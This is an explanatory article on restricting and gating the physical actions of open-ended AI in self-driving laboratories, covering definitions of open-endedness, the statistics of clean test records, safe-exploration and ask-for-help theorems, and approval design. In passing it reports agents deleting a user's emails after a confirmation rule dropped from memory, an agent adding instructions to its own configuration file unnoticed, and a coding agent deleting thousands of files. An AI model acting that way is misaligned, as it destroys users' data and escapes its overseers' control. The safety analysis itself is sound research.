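# Limiting catastrophic real-world actions by open-ended AI: restricted access, gated action and approval before execution

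## Open-ended AI and its actions in the world

Open-ended AI is artificial intelligence that keeps producing results that are new to its observers and that they can still learn from. The idea goes back to artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers and took biological evolution as its model of endless invention. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up, and many now use large language models to generate variations and select among them. They hope to apply such systems to problems where nobody can specify the answer beforehand, such as finding a new material or drug.

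Open-ended AI systems are hard to supervise because someone who cannot foresee what a system will propose cannot list every proposal to forbid. The risk is greater when the system can run a furnace, order DNA or delete records than when it only produces text that a reader can discard, because some of those actions do irreversible damage. One approach is to limit the system's actions while leaving it largely free to generate ideas. The people in charge restrict which equipment it can reach, check what it is about to do, and hold back the riskiest steps until someone approves them.

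### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives a precise definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of "artifacts" (designs, programs, theories, anything), and an observer tries to predict the next ones from those already seen. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

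Suppose a program proposes a few chemical reactions every day, and a chemist reads them until the end of March. If the program is novel, then for any later proposal, such as one from June, there is a still later one that would be harder for her to predict from what she has read. If the program is learnable, reading on until June would let her predict the December proposals better than she could have if she had stopped in March.

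Hughes and colleagues use a television set to show why both conditions are necessary. If the set shows pure static, it is learnable because the viewer soon works out that the picture is random, but after that the picture gets no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, it continues to surprise the viewer, but the viewer can't learn anything from the old channels that helps predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse learns nothing from a series of aircraft designs, a student of aerospace engineering learns a great deal, and an alien who knows far more about the subject may find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority on questions of safety.

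Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper first posted in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML the following year, adopt this definition and restate it. They write $A_t$ for the artifact at time $t$ and $M_t$ for the observer's predictive state after seeing everything up to $t$. A loss $\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t'})$ measures how badly the observer, with the knowledge of time $t$, predicts the artifact that appears at $t'$. With $e(t,t')$ as shorthand for the expected value of that loss, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t'})]$, novelty is the condition

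$$\text{for all } t<t' \text{ there is some } t^*>t' \text{ with } e(t,t^*) > e(t,t')$$

and learnability is

$$e(t',t^*) < e(t,t^*) \text{ whenever } t<t'<t^*.$$

If $t$ is March, $t'$ is June and $t^*$ is December, these are the two statements about the chemist. In the first line, we look further ahead while her knowledge stays fixed. In the second, she learns more before the same December proposal arrives.

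Learnability gives the program's supervisors only limited reassurance. It means that watching longer reduces the error, but the reduction may be slight and the error may stay large. The loss also measures surprise rather than harm, and even a perfectly predictable reaction can explode. Sheth and colleagues therefore add a quantity, $h(A_{t'}) \geq 0$, for the harm an artifact does, and define its risk as the harm that the observer expects on present knowledge, $R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$. A low estimate for the June proposals gives no assurance about the December ones.

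### From results to actions

The reaction program has so far produced a *result*, in this case a piece of text. Designs and hypotheses are also results. Running the reaction is a *consequential action*, meaning one that changes something outside the system's own computation. Heating a reactor, ordering DNA and deleting records are all consequential actions.

Hughes and colleagues note that what an open-ended system invents may serve bad purposes as well as good ones. A recipe for a poison, for example, is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a person still has to read the recipe, obtain the ingredients and carry it out, and each step gives somebody else a chance to notice. Those chances disappear when the system itself acts at once. A chemist can discard a program's bad idea before anyone tries it, but she can't undo an experiment the program has already run.

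A human reviewer also learns less from reading a proposed action than she once did. Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google (2026) point out in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* that nobody can tell from the code alone whether a laboratory command is safe, because its safety depends on the state of the equipment at that moment. An instruction to draw liquid from a certain well is fine when the well is full, but if the well is empty it fills the pipette with air and spoils whatever comes next. King (2026), a pioneer of laboratory automation, warns in the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines of this kind could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions".

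*Catastrophe* here means irreparable harm at the scale being discussed. This might be a fatal fire or the loss of the only sample of a cell line for one laboratory, or the release of a pathogen for a population. These scales call for very different amounts of caution, so any mention of a catastrophe should specify its scale.

A *gate* is a point that a proposed action must pass before it can take effect. It can be as simple as a rule in a furnace controller that rejects any temperature above a set maximum. *Approval before execution* is a gate at which the action runs only if a person, or a program with the authority to decide, approves it; if there is no answer, it does not run. A log that a supervisor reads the next morning may be very useful, but it is not a gate, because the action has already taken effect.

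### Where the proposal came from

Before the laboratory agents existed, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) had already described a tension between creativity and control. While the designer of an ordinary learning system specifies the product, the designer of an open-ended one sets up incentives and conditions and waits to see what emerges, which is more like regulating an economy. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study what they like and publish everything, including better ways of killing people. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it, and progress probably stalls.

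Ecoffet and colleagues listed *selective discovery* as a research problem: how to find the desirable points in a space of possibilities without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. Their simplest test case was to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without the robot ever driving into a wall. They also suggested that people might step in to stop an agent before it caused harm. At the time, they considered open-ended search in the physical world too expensive to be practical, and expected the near-term trouble to come from agents that behaved well in a simulator and badly outside it.

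Four years later, Hughes and colleagues still described the leading open-ended systems as confined to narrow simulated environments. But they were more specific about what would change outside those environments, saying that the danger grows when an open-ended system takes immediate action in its environment. As possible remedies, they suggested safe exploration, which studies how a learning system can try things out without disaster, and methods that penalise a system for large side effects.

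Sheth and colleagues propose constraining consequential actions while methods of oversight and evaluation mature, for example by limiting interventions in the real world or by keeping the system in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). How tight the limits should be depends on the setting, since in their view there are trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety. A system that makes art or games can have more freedom, while one that does science or controls robots may need tighter limits until oversight is adequate. They set no test for when oversight has become adequate.

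None of these papers tests the limits it proposes. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations, and Sheth and colleagues describe their list as research directions, not complete solutions. The papers give reason to think that limits on action are the right place to start, but the people who build and run the equipment will have to determine whether those limits work.

### The self-driving laboratory

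Much of that equipment stands in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and automated machines carry them out. The work repeats in four steps. In the *design* step, the software picks the next experiment, such as trying a certain oxidant at a certain concentration. In the *make* step, a robot measures out the chemicals and mixes or heats them. An instrument then *tests* the product, and the software *analyses* the measurement and uses it to design the next round. King insists that this closed loop is what defines a self-driving laboratory, and that a robot repeating a fixed procedure is ordinary automation, however fast it works.

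King's own group built two forerunners of the self-driving laboratory. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, was the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through repeated cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Eve, which screened compounds for drug discovery and appeared in print in 2015, set the pattern for later laboratories. The facilities have since grown considerably. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon University's shared laboratory links more than 80 major instruments, with mobile robots carrying samples between them. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes an experiment with OpenAI in which an AI agent connected to the robots of the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 different reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent compared with a published benchmark.

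### Who did what in 2026

Agents have gone furthest in testing and analysis. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published on 20 November 2026, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto describe a trial in which an agent chose the measurements on a real instrument that separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass. The aim was to find which of six oxidants best turned a simple compound into a dye. The agent decided the order in which to measure 28 small wells, submitted the runs, interpreted the spectra, flagged two wells where the sample transfer seemed to have failed, and ranked the oxidants. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results without receiving a message from a researcher.

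The agent suggested which oxidants to compare, but chemists reviewed the design and people prepared the plate. A researcher approved the limits of the campaign and separately switched on the agent's ability to execute actions. The agent made none of the reactions, so only people handled the strong oxidants.

Delley and colleagues reported in October that agents at Google had written and run programs for a liquid-handling robot, though only with dyes and water. In one trial, the agent was supposed to halve the concentration of four dyes at every step, but it noticed from the measurements that three of them were being diluted by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. It suspected poor mixing. A human operator reviewed the video and found the mechanical cause: the pipette tips were touching the bottom of the wells, where they picked up the densest dye and sometimes got blocked. The agent then raised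 the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed its mixing routine, and the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. In another trial, the agent worked on a set task without supervision.

AI has also been used with hotter, less forgiving equipment. A Chinese news report of 29 August, 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), recounts how Google researchers described a home-built furnace to the company's Gemini model, which worked out how to grow three semiconductors in it and translated the plan into machine code. All three grew at the first attempt. A harder material took 25 rounds of experiments, with researchers picking from 272 candidate recipes, and at first only 11.5 percent of attempts to repeat the success worked. The main cause of failure was oxygen leaking past the furnace's seals. After staff cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the success rate rose to 68 percent.

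Choosing what to investigate has remained mostly a human job. In the A-Lab at Berkeley, robots grind, bake and X-ray powders and an AI agent proposes further rounds of experiments, but Scientific American found that people still set the direction. Some evidence suggests that agents are weak at this step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in biology laboratories and asked for the next experiment. The best two met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. These criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks, and the figure may understate the agents' ability.

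The system presented on 29 October in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) is probably the nearest thing to open-ended AI in a physical laboratory. Its agents generated and rejected research questions of their own, derived a theoretical result about how quantum spins in diamond respond to microwave pulses, and designed experiments to challenge it. The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements then showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and revised the procedure without loosening their criteria. A revised experiment supported the prediction. The agents chose both the question and the physical test, in a field where a mistake presumably wastes little more than instrument time.

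### Systems that are only partly open-ended

Most agents in use are far from meeting the definition of open-endedness. The one in Toronto had only 28 wells to choose from, so its choices would eventually stop surprising an observer. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models trained on a fixed body of data are not open-ended either, at least for an observer who can model that data. They say that some systems may be open-ended only up to a certain time horizon, and give the example of AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. Sheth and colleagues describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones, and say that fully open-ended models are not yet widely deployed.

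Whether a system is strictly open-ended matters less for safety than it might seem. The novelty condition covers an endless future, so no finite record can settle whether a system meets it. A laboratory manager has to worry about the next few months, when one unforeseen action could start a fire. Memory and the ability to adapt move a system along the continuum towards open-endedness, and they already make behaviour harder to predict in agents that will never be strictly open-ended.

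Sheth and colleagues cite a case in which a user told an agent built on OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the mechanism that condenses older text dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. The user could not stop it remotely. The requirement to ask first had existed only as text in the agent's memory, so the agent could still delete email after that text was gone.

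## Why trial and error cannot show which actions are safe

Trial and error is a poor way to learn whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe. A rare catastrophe seldom occurs during a test of practical length, and a test can reveal one only by causing it. Trial and error works well when a mistake would do little damage, such as spoiling a laboratory sample. In that case, a laboratory manager could let the system use the equipment and give it more freedom after a long run without accidents.

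### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1-(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}$, or about 63 percent. Self-driving laboratories already work at this scale. The agent that OpenAI connected to Ginkgo's robots ran more than 36,000 reactions. If each reaction carried the same hypothetical risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 97 percent.

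Testing would probably not have revealed the danger. If the failure rate is $p$, then $n$ trials in a row go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives $p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication and were tempted to conclude that it never happens. So 3,000 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, all 3,000 runs would still go well about three times in four.

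People who test AI systems use this arithmetic too. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the exact formula for any confidence level and calculates that about 45 clean episodes of a simulated robot task are enough to certify a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, calls for a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1 percent of the time. A laboratory that plans 10,000 actions and wants to keep the total chance of catastrophe under 1 percent has a far stricter target. It needs a rate below one in a million per action, and therefore about three million clean runs.

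An example from outside AI is the December 2007 reactor explosion at T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Florida, which killed four people and injured 32, according to *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition*. The Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, found that the reactor was making its 175th batch of a gasoline additive. Even if the previous 174 batches had all gone without incident, they would only have ruled out an explosion rate above 1.7 percent per batch, and there had in fact been several near-misses.

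Some harms take several steps, and for these a clean record is even harder to interpret. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four stages, where testers have started an agent ten times at each stage and seen it fail every time. How many attempts can the agent then make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent? If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the test results cover at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, they cover only 10. (A half-finished product that keeps on a shelf would let a laboratory agent retain its progress in this way.)

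Those figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before, and the tests do not check this. A hidden flaw that affects every attempt can make the figures wrong. For example, an agent with a 1 percent chance of passing each of two independent stages will pass both at the first attempt 1 time in 10,000, but this rises to 1 time in 100 if one flaw makes both attempts succeed or fail together.

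### Safety certificates that lapse

The $3/n$ rule also requires later actions to resemble the tested ones. An open-ended system gives no such assurance, and Sheth and colleagues have a formula for what can go wrong. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest expected harm $R_t$ that an observer will accept. Sheth and colleagues say that a safety certificate fails over time if

$$\text{there are } t<t'<t^* \text{ with } R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon .$$

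For the chemist who stops reading in March, this means the June proposals fall within her limit but the December ones do not. Because the December proposals are novel, she no longer has a reason to apply the June result to them, though their novelty does not necessarily make them more harmful.

The formula is too optimistic in one respect. Both estimates use what the chemist knows in March, so the formula describes a chemist who already sees a risk in December. If nobody has imagined the dangerous proposal, her estimate stays low and the certificate still looks valid.

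The agent may also change after it is certified, without any change to the certificate. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Any test done before the job first ran was done on an agent with different instructions.

### An agent that tries everything

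Letting a system explore until it has learned which actions are safe can go very wrong, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent is a reinforcement learner, which repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Much of the theory of such agents assumes *ergodicity*, which means that some course of action leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake.

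Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments with traps. They ask what happens to an agent that is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every such environment its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it can still get from its current situation. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it can do no better inside the trap.

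Cohen and colleagues also need a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that in the true environment no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever. They prove that any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops meeting recognisable situations in which a fixed series of actions would have at least some fixed chance of causing it. They call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction becomes inaccessible, because an agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

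The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that in the first, an agent has poured a certain acid into a waste tank nine times and will never do so again, though it keeps having the chance. The second world is identical except that a tenth pour would bring maximal reward forever. The agent has had the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it therefore never gets the maximal reward, and by the No Heaven assumption its present rewards fall short of that. So it is not optimal in the second world, which contradicts the requirement that it be optimal in all worlds. It must therefore pour a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh.

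An asymptotically optimal agent thus repeats every computable course of action infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing the event each time, the chance that the event has not happened after $m$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, that chance is less than 1 percent after 500 attempts.

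An agent can avoid this fate by giving up on optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until an unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent values trying the uncertain action once at about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the other, so it explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the probability that the action will never give a reward at 102/103, and exploring is no longer worthwhile. It may therefore miss the higher reward forever. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

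### Asking instead of trying

A child who wonders about flying can ask an adult. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model this idea in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of $T$ steps, an agent sees an input $x_t$ describing its situation, then either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows the agent what they would do.

The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all $T$ steps. A payoff of 0.9999 looks excellent, but over 10,000 steps it gives the 37 percent of the first calculation above. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a reactor exploded and not how likely it was to explode. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe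 minus its own:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$.

To learn anything from the mentor, the agent must be able to apply an answer from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

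If the agent is in situation $x$ and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$, safety falls by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as $T$ grows for any algorithm that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps. In some environments, then, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

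The proof divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and which one it is follows no pattern. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent asks nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in those. A wrong guess adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk, but wrong guesses are so numerous that the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is less than 1 in 70,000.

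The second theorem is more hopeful. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of complexity. The *Littlestone dimension* is roughly the number of mistakes that a hostile teacher can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the inputs can arrive in any order, even a malicious one. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If only this is finite, the inputs must also be *σ-smooth*, which means that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be in a uniform random draw. For two possible actions, the expected regret and the expected number of questions $|Q_T|$ are then

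$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\in O\!\left(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[|Q_T|]\in O\!\left(T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\left(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\log T+\mathrm{diam}(x)^n\right)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the relevant dimension of the policy class, $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a situation, and $\mathrm{diam}(x)$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, $\sigma$ drops out. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero as $T$ grows.

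The regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks may go to zero very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if one quantity describes the situation, the regret over a million steps is about 0.01 and the agent asks on 10 percent of them. With ten quantities, which is not many for a chemical experiment, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks on 72 percent of steps.

### The algorithm on five batches

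Suppose an agent runs an oxidation and has to decide for each batch whether to dilute the oxidant first. The input is the oxidant's concentration on a scale from 0 to 1. The mentor dilutes above 0.6, but the agent knows only that the mentor's limit is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. It gives each of these four rules a weight. For each batch, it picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights and sees what that rule proposes. Then it looks for the nearest earlier case in which it asked and the mentor chose the same action. If that case is more than 0.05 away, it asks again. Say that it happens to draw the 0.8 rule every time:

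| Batch | Concentration | Proposal | Nearest case with the same answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | don't dilute | none | asks; mentor doesn't dilute |
| 2 | 0.33 | don't dilute | 0.30 | runs without asking |
| 3 | 0.70 | don't dilute | 0.30 | asks; mentor dilutes |
| 4 | 0.58 | don't dilute | 0.30 | asks; mentor doesn't dilute |
| 5 | 0.62 | don't dilute | 0.58 | runs without asking |

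In batch 3, the agent learns that a strong oxidant needs diluting without having to see what happens when it isn't diluted. In batch 5, the agent makes a mistake, because the mentor would have diluted. The theory allows for some mistakes of this kind but limits how much they add to the chance of catastrophe. The nearest case is 0.04 away, so if $L$ is 0.5, this mistake adds at most 0.02. The algorithm also queries the mentor on a small, random share of steps and lowers the weight of every rule whose output differs from the mentor's answer. The 0.8 rule gradually loses influence, and such mistakes become rare.

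But suppose an undiluted batch always explodes at 0.62. The payoff then drops from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.04, so $L$ must be at least 25, and the bound on the regret is at least 50 times weaker. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that danger increases gradually.

### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of inputs, so it doesn't count the harm when a bad action leads to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. In its model, the agent's actions affect its later situations, perhaps permanently, and nobody resets it. The agent has to earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster.

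They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing shows the agent which is which. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, its regret grows with every later step. (Asymptotic optimality would forgive it, since nothing better is possible in Hell.)

The new algorithm also follows a default rule in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. Under similar conditions on the mentor's policy and on similarity, the total regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the average of each per step tends to zero. The proof shows that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough in the earlier model, whatever the payoffs, will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor here. Plaut and colleagues say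 the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it needs a lot of computation and its bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. They expect data collected beforehand to help considerably.

### Caution about the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead make the agent itself pessimistic. It keeps a set of world-models, which predict the results of each action, and updates each model's probability from experience. It then adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, say 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. If that value is zero, the agent defers to a mentor. It also defers, at random, when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Over time it earns at least as much reward as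 the mentor and defers less and less.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent is never the first to cause $E$; only the mentor can be. Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on $E$.

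This proof uses a world $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until $E$ happens, no experience can favour the true world over $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore continues to consider $\mu_E$ possible and avoids $E$, even without being told what $E$ is. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$. If that is 1 percent, a $\beta$ of 0.9999 gives 99 percent assurance. If it is one in a billion, which is plausible for a complicated event, $\beta$ must be within about $10^{-11}$ of 1 for the same assurance. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action can raise the starting probabilities.

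*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is now a large number that the designer sets. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and fears a large loss. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to $-1$ or lower. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. The paper also shows that the agent does about as well as the best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

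No computer can run this agent exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple world-models. A more basic difficulty for open-ended AI is that, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, their agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it will never reach an outcome that takes more skill than any of its mentors has. This matters to a laboratory that wants a catalyst nobody has ever made, because making one would be an unprecedented event.

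Removing the mentor does not solve the problem either. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can decline to act when an input looks unfamiliar. This works if some inputs are close enough to past experience that a mistake on them would be tolerable. If every input is far from past experience, the agent cannot safely find out when acting would be beneficial.

### How much of this applies to a real laboratory

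These theorems show that an agent's own trials can't guarantee safety without some further assumption or outside help. They don't predict that any particular robot chemist will cause an explosion, because they all concern the worst case, and real laboratories are not that bad. Nobody builds agents that must become optimal in every computable world, and in chemistry the safe action does not switch at random from one narrow band of concentrations to the next.

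The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter also suggests a remedy. If every event must either happen or become inaccessible, engineers can make the dangerous ones inaccessible. This could seriously limit an agent that is supposed to be able to do anything, but a furnace controller that rejects temperatures above a maximum rules out one kind of event and still allows most of the research.

The guarantees are only relative to the mentor, who can be wrong. If the mentor's choices carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step, an agent with zero regret still has a 63 percent chance of one over 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there is no such person.

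Asking a mentor also differs from asking for approval. In these models, the mentor shows the agent what to do, whereas in approval before execution a person judges what the agent wants to do, which may be much harder. Cohen and colleagues say that letting mentors block risky actions would be better than their own method if mentors could recognise those actions as they arose. They doubt that mentors can do so in complex environments. A chemist might never think to combine two reagents in a certain order, yet fail to see the danger when a program proposes it. The theorems therefore give no assurance about approval, whatever reviewers' error rates turn out to be.

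Similarity is just as troublesome, because the algorithms need a perfect measure of the distance between situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the two spots would place them far apart. This is true, but it assumes that somebody already knows where the jump is. In a laboratory, the description might also leave out what matters. For example, a similarity score based only on recipes would not reflect a failing cooling system, and the operators at T2 reported a cooling problem before the explosion.

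The best objection to this argument is that chemists don't learn by blind trial. They know a lot about which mixtures release heat, and they can test a few grams before they fill a reactor. After the T2 explosion, the CSB tested the company's recipe and worked out the most likely way it had failed, without running it in another 2,450-gallon reactor.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) makes a similar point about the $3/n$ rule. It argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" about that knowledge. If established chemistry provides as much evidence that a mixture is safe as 27,000 clean trials would, another 3,000 clean trials lower the upper bound to 1 in 10,000.

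I find this objection convincing for familiar chemistry but much less so for open-ended AI, which is meant to explore beyond existing knowledge. Prior knowledge can also be wrong. The CSB found that T2 had not recognised the hazard of a runaway reaction, so the company's own estimate of the risk would have been far too low.

### What a manager can do with 3,000 clean runs

A manager can still use 3,000 clean runs to justify a limited number of further runs of the same kind, with the same equipment and the same version of the agent. That record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the risk of at least one failure is about 1 percent over ten more runs and 63 percent over a thousand. This may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a ruined plate, but not if it is a fatal fire. When the agent rewrites its instructions, gains a new tool or moves on to a new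 class of compounds, the count of clean runs should go back to zero unless there is a scientific reason why the old runs are still relevant.

The work on mentors supports asking before the first attempt at an unfamiliar action, and planning for many questions early on. The laboratory should record the state of the equipment with each answer, so that people can later tell whether the situation is the same. Random checks on familiar-looking actions are also worthwhile, because the similarity measure will sometimes be wrong.

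An action that could cause a catastrophe should not run unchecked just because it has caused no accidents so far or resembles earlier actions. Before the first run, someone has to work out from the chemistry and the equipment what could happen, or make the worst outcome physically impossible.

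## Deciding which actions need approval

A self-driving laboratory can propose more actions in a day than its staff can examine, so someone has to decide which ones wait for approval. US employers already have to make this decision for human workers in laboratories that use hazardous chemicals. The workplace safety rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) require a written plan that includes when an operation needs prior approval, but they let the employer choose those operations.

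An accident at Texas Tech University in January 2010 shows what can happen when a limit is set only in speech. Two graduate students were making an explosive compound. Their supervisors believed they had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but the CSB found no formal system for communicating the limit or checking that students followed it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *CSB Suggests New Safety Guidelines for Academic Labs*. The first batches weighed 300 milligrams. The students then made 10 grams, 100 times the intended limit, so that one batch would be enough for all their tests. It exploded while the senior student was breaking up clumps, according to Lab Manager's *2014-15 Product Resource Guide*. The student lost three fingers and suffered burns and a perforated eye, according to CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011).

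Suppose a laboratory's agent proposes 400 actions a day. Of these, 360 are routine measurements, such as weighing a vial or taking a spectrum. Another 36 are new procedures within established limits, such as a familiar reaction at an untried temperature below the approved maximum. The other four are new reactions or changes of scale. One person approving all 400 in an eight-hour shift would have an average of 72 seconds for each.

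### Five questions

The laboratory can sort these actions by asking five questions about each:

1. How bad is the worst plausible outcome? The answer should be concrete, such as "a lost vial" or "a fire with someone in the room".
2. Can the laboratory undo it? If so, the loss shrinks to the cost of undoing it.
3. How far can it spread? A spill that stays in a tray ruins one experiment, but solvent vapour can reach a flame across the room.
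4. How new is the action? A familiar reaction in a bigger vessel counts as new. A vessel ten times as wide holds 1,000 times as much reacting liquid but has only 100 times the surface through which heat can escape.
5. How long is there to intervene? If trouble builds up over an hour, an alarm may be enough. If it takes seconds, the decision has to come before the action.

Software agents can act so fast that users have very little time to intervene. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600 files.

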